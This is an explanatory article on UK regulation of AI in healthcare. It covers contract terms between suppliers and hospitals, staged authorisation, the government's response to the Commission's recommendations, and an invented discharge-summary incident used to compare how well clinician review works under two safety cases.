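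As summarised in Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, three of the 44 recommendations directly concern keeping review effective. Recommendation 28 is that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should state clearly who is responsible for what, including who delivers the required risk controls. Under Recommendation 30, the UK's health departments would define good practice in AI readiness and what they expect of organisations. Recommendation 33 makes providers responsible for ensuring that staff are well equipped to use AI.

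Recommendation 28 could make the biggest difference to review. England's safety standards already expect manufacturers to tell hospitals which controls they rely on the hospitals to carry out, but a contract can add consequences. For a discharge summary tool, the contract could require the supplier to give 30 days' notice of a model update and share its test results on how many errors users catch. The hospital could agree to give clinicians eight minutes to review each summary and to report each month how many planted errors they catch. Both could agree that the hospital will stop using the tool if the catch rate stays below 80%.

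A contract settles who pays between the hospital and the supplier, but the patient hasn't signed it and can still sue. A large supplier could also use the contract to make the hospital responsible for every control, with a clause that reads only "the customer shall ensure clinician review". That would allocate responsibility clearly without making the patient any safer. A hospital should accept responsibility for a control only if it has the means to carry it out.

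The Commission also wants staged authorisation, which the MHRA likens to a learner driver's L-plates. New AI models would go into use under close supervision and tight restrictions, and would get fuller authorisation if they performed well. HTN reports that this could involve extra risk controls, further evidence collection, and partnerships with providers that can show they are ready for AI.

Before a tool is widely used, a pilot would be a good opportunity to measure how often clinicians catch its errors. But the rate in well-prepared hospitals may not hold elsewhere. Supervising clinicians remain part of the system after authorisation, so they need testing as well as the tool, in both ordinary and well-prepared hospitals.

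In MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 6 October, the government "accepts all 44 recommendations" and sets out next steps for each. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), the response makes no immediate change to the law. Its ten priorities for the next year include risk controls in real-world use, workforce training and stronger accountability. Gowling WLG, another law firm, adds in *AI In Healthcare* (2026) that the government has committed to new legislation but is still developing the detail. A hospital that buys a tool now has to write these terms into its contract itself.

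Providers will also need to find staff for this work. Mondaq expects the changes to increase the burden on providers, who would have to collect performance data and respond to it. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, said the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed. A readiness standard that every hospital could meet through paperwork alone would not change the situation of doctors on the wards.

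### One incident under two safety cases

In this invented case, a hospital uses software to draft discharge summaries, and the supplier updates the model in April. In early June the software drafts a summary for a 74-year-old man admitted with failing kidneys. His doctors have stopped ramipril, a blood pressure drug that can make the problem worse. The draft presents a normal kidney test from last winter as his latest result and asks the GP to restart the ramipril. A junior doctor approves it at 6:10 pm after 40 seconds. The GP restarts the drug, and a week later the man is back in hospital.

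Under the first safety case, which states that "a clinician reviews every summary", the investigator finds a log showing the doctor's name and her 40-second review. The supplier points to its manual, which told users to check every draft. The hospital sends the doctor on a course and reminds her colleagues to read carefully. The man's lawyer bases the claim on her negligence. Nobody asks whether the update made outdated results more common, and the doctor on the next evening shift also has 40 seconds to review each summary.

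Under the second, the hospital had promised the doctor eight minutes per summary, and a summary was to wait if she had less than five. The records show that she had 20 minutes for 14 summaries because a colleague was ill, and that the ward manager had asked her to clear them all. They also show that the share of planted outdated results caught in review had fallen from 82% before the update to 61% by the end of May, below the hospital's minimum of 70%. The safety officer had two weeks to respond, and that deadline had not yet passed.

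The doctor still has to explain why she approved a summary that should have waited. But the hospital has to answer for the rota, the manager's instruction and a deadline that left a failing safeguard in place for two weeks. The supplier has to show what it tested before the update. Each also has something to fix, such as making the software block approval when a doctor has had a draft open for only 40 seconds. A specification doesn't always protect the doctor, because the records would have counted against her if they had shown a quiet evening and eight free minutes.

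The second hospital has also created evidence that a lawyer could use against it, a report showing that doctors were missing 39% of these errors a week before the man went home. The first hospital has no such report because it never measured anything. As long as not measuring is safer in court, some hospitals will prefer not to, which is a good reason for contracts and regulators to require measurement. A hospital that had agreed to measure review and didn't would then have to explain why it had no figures.
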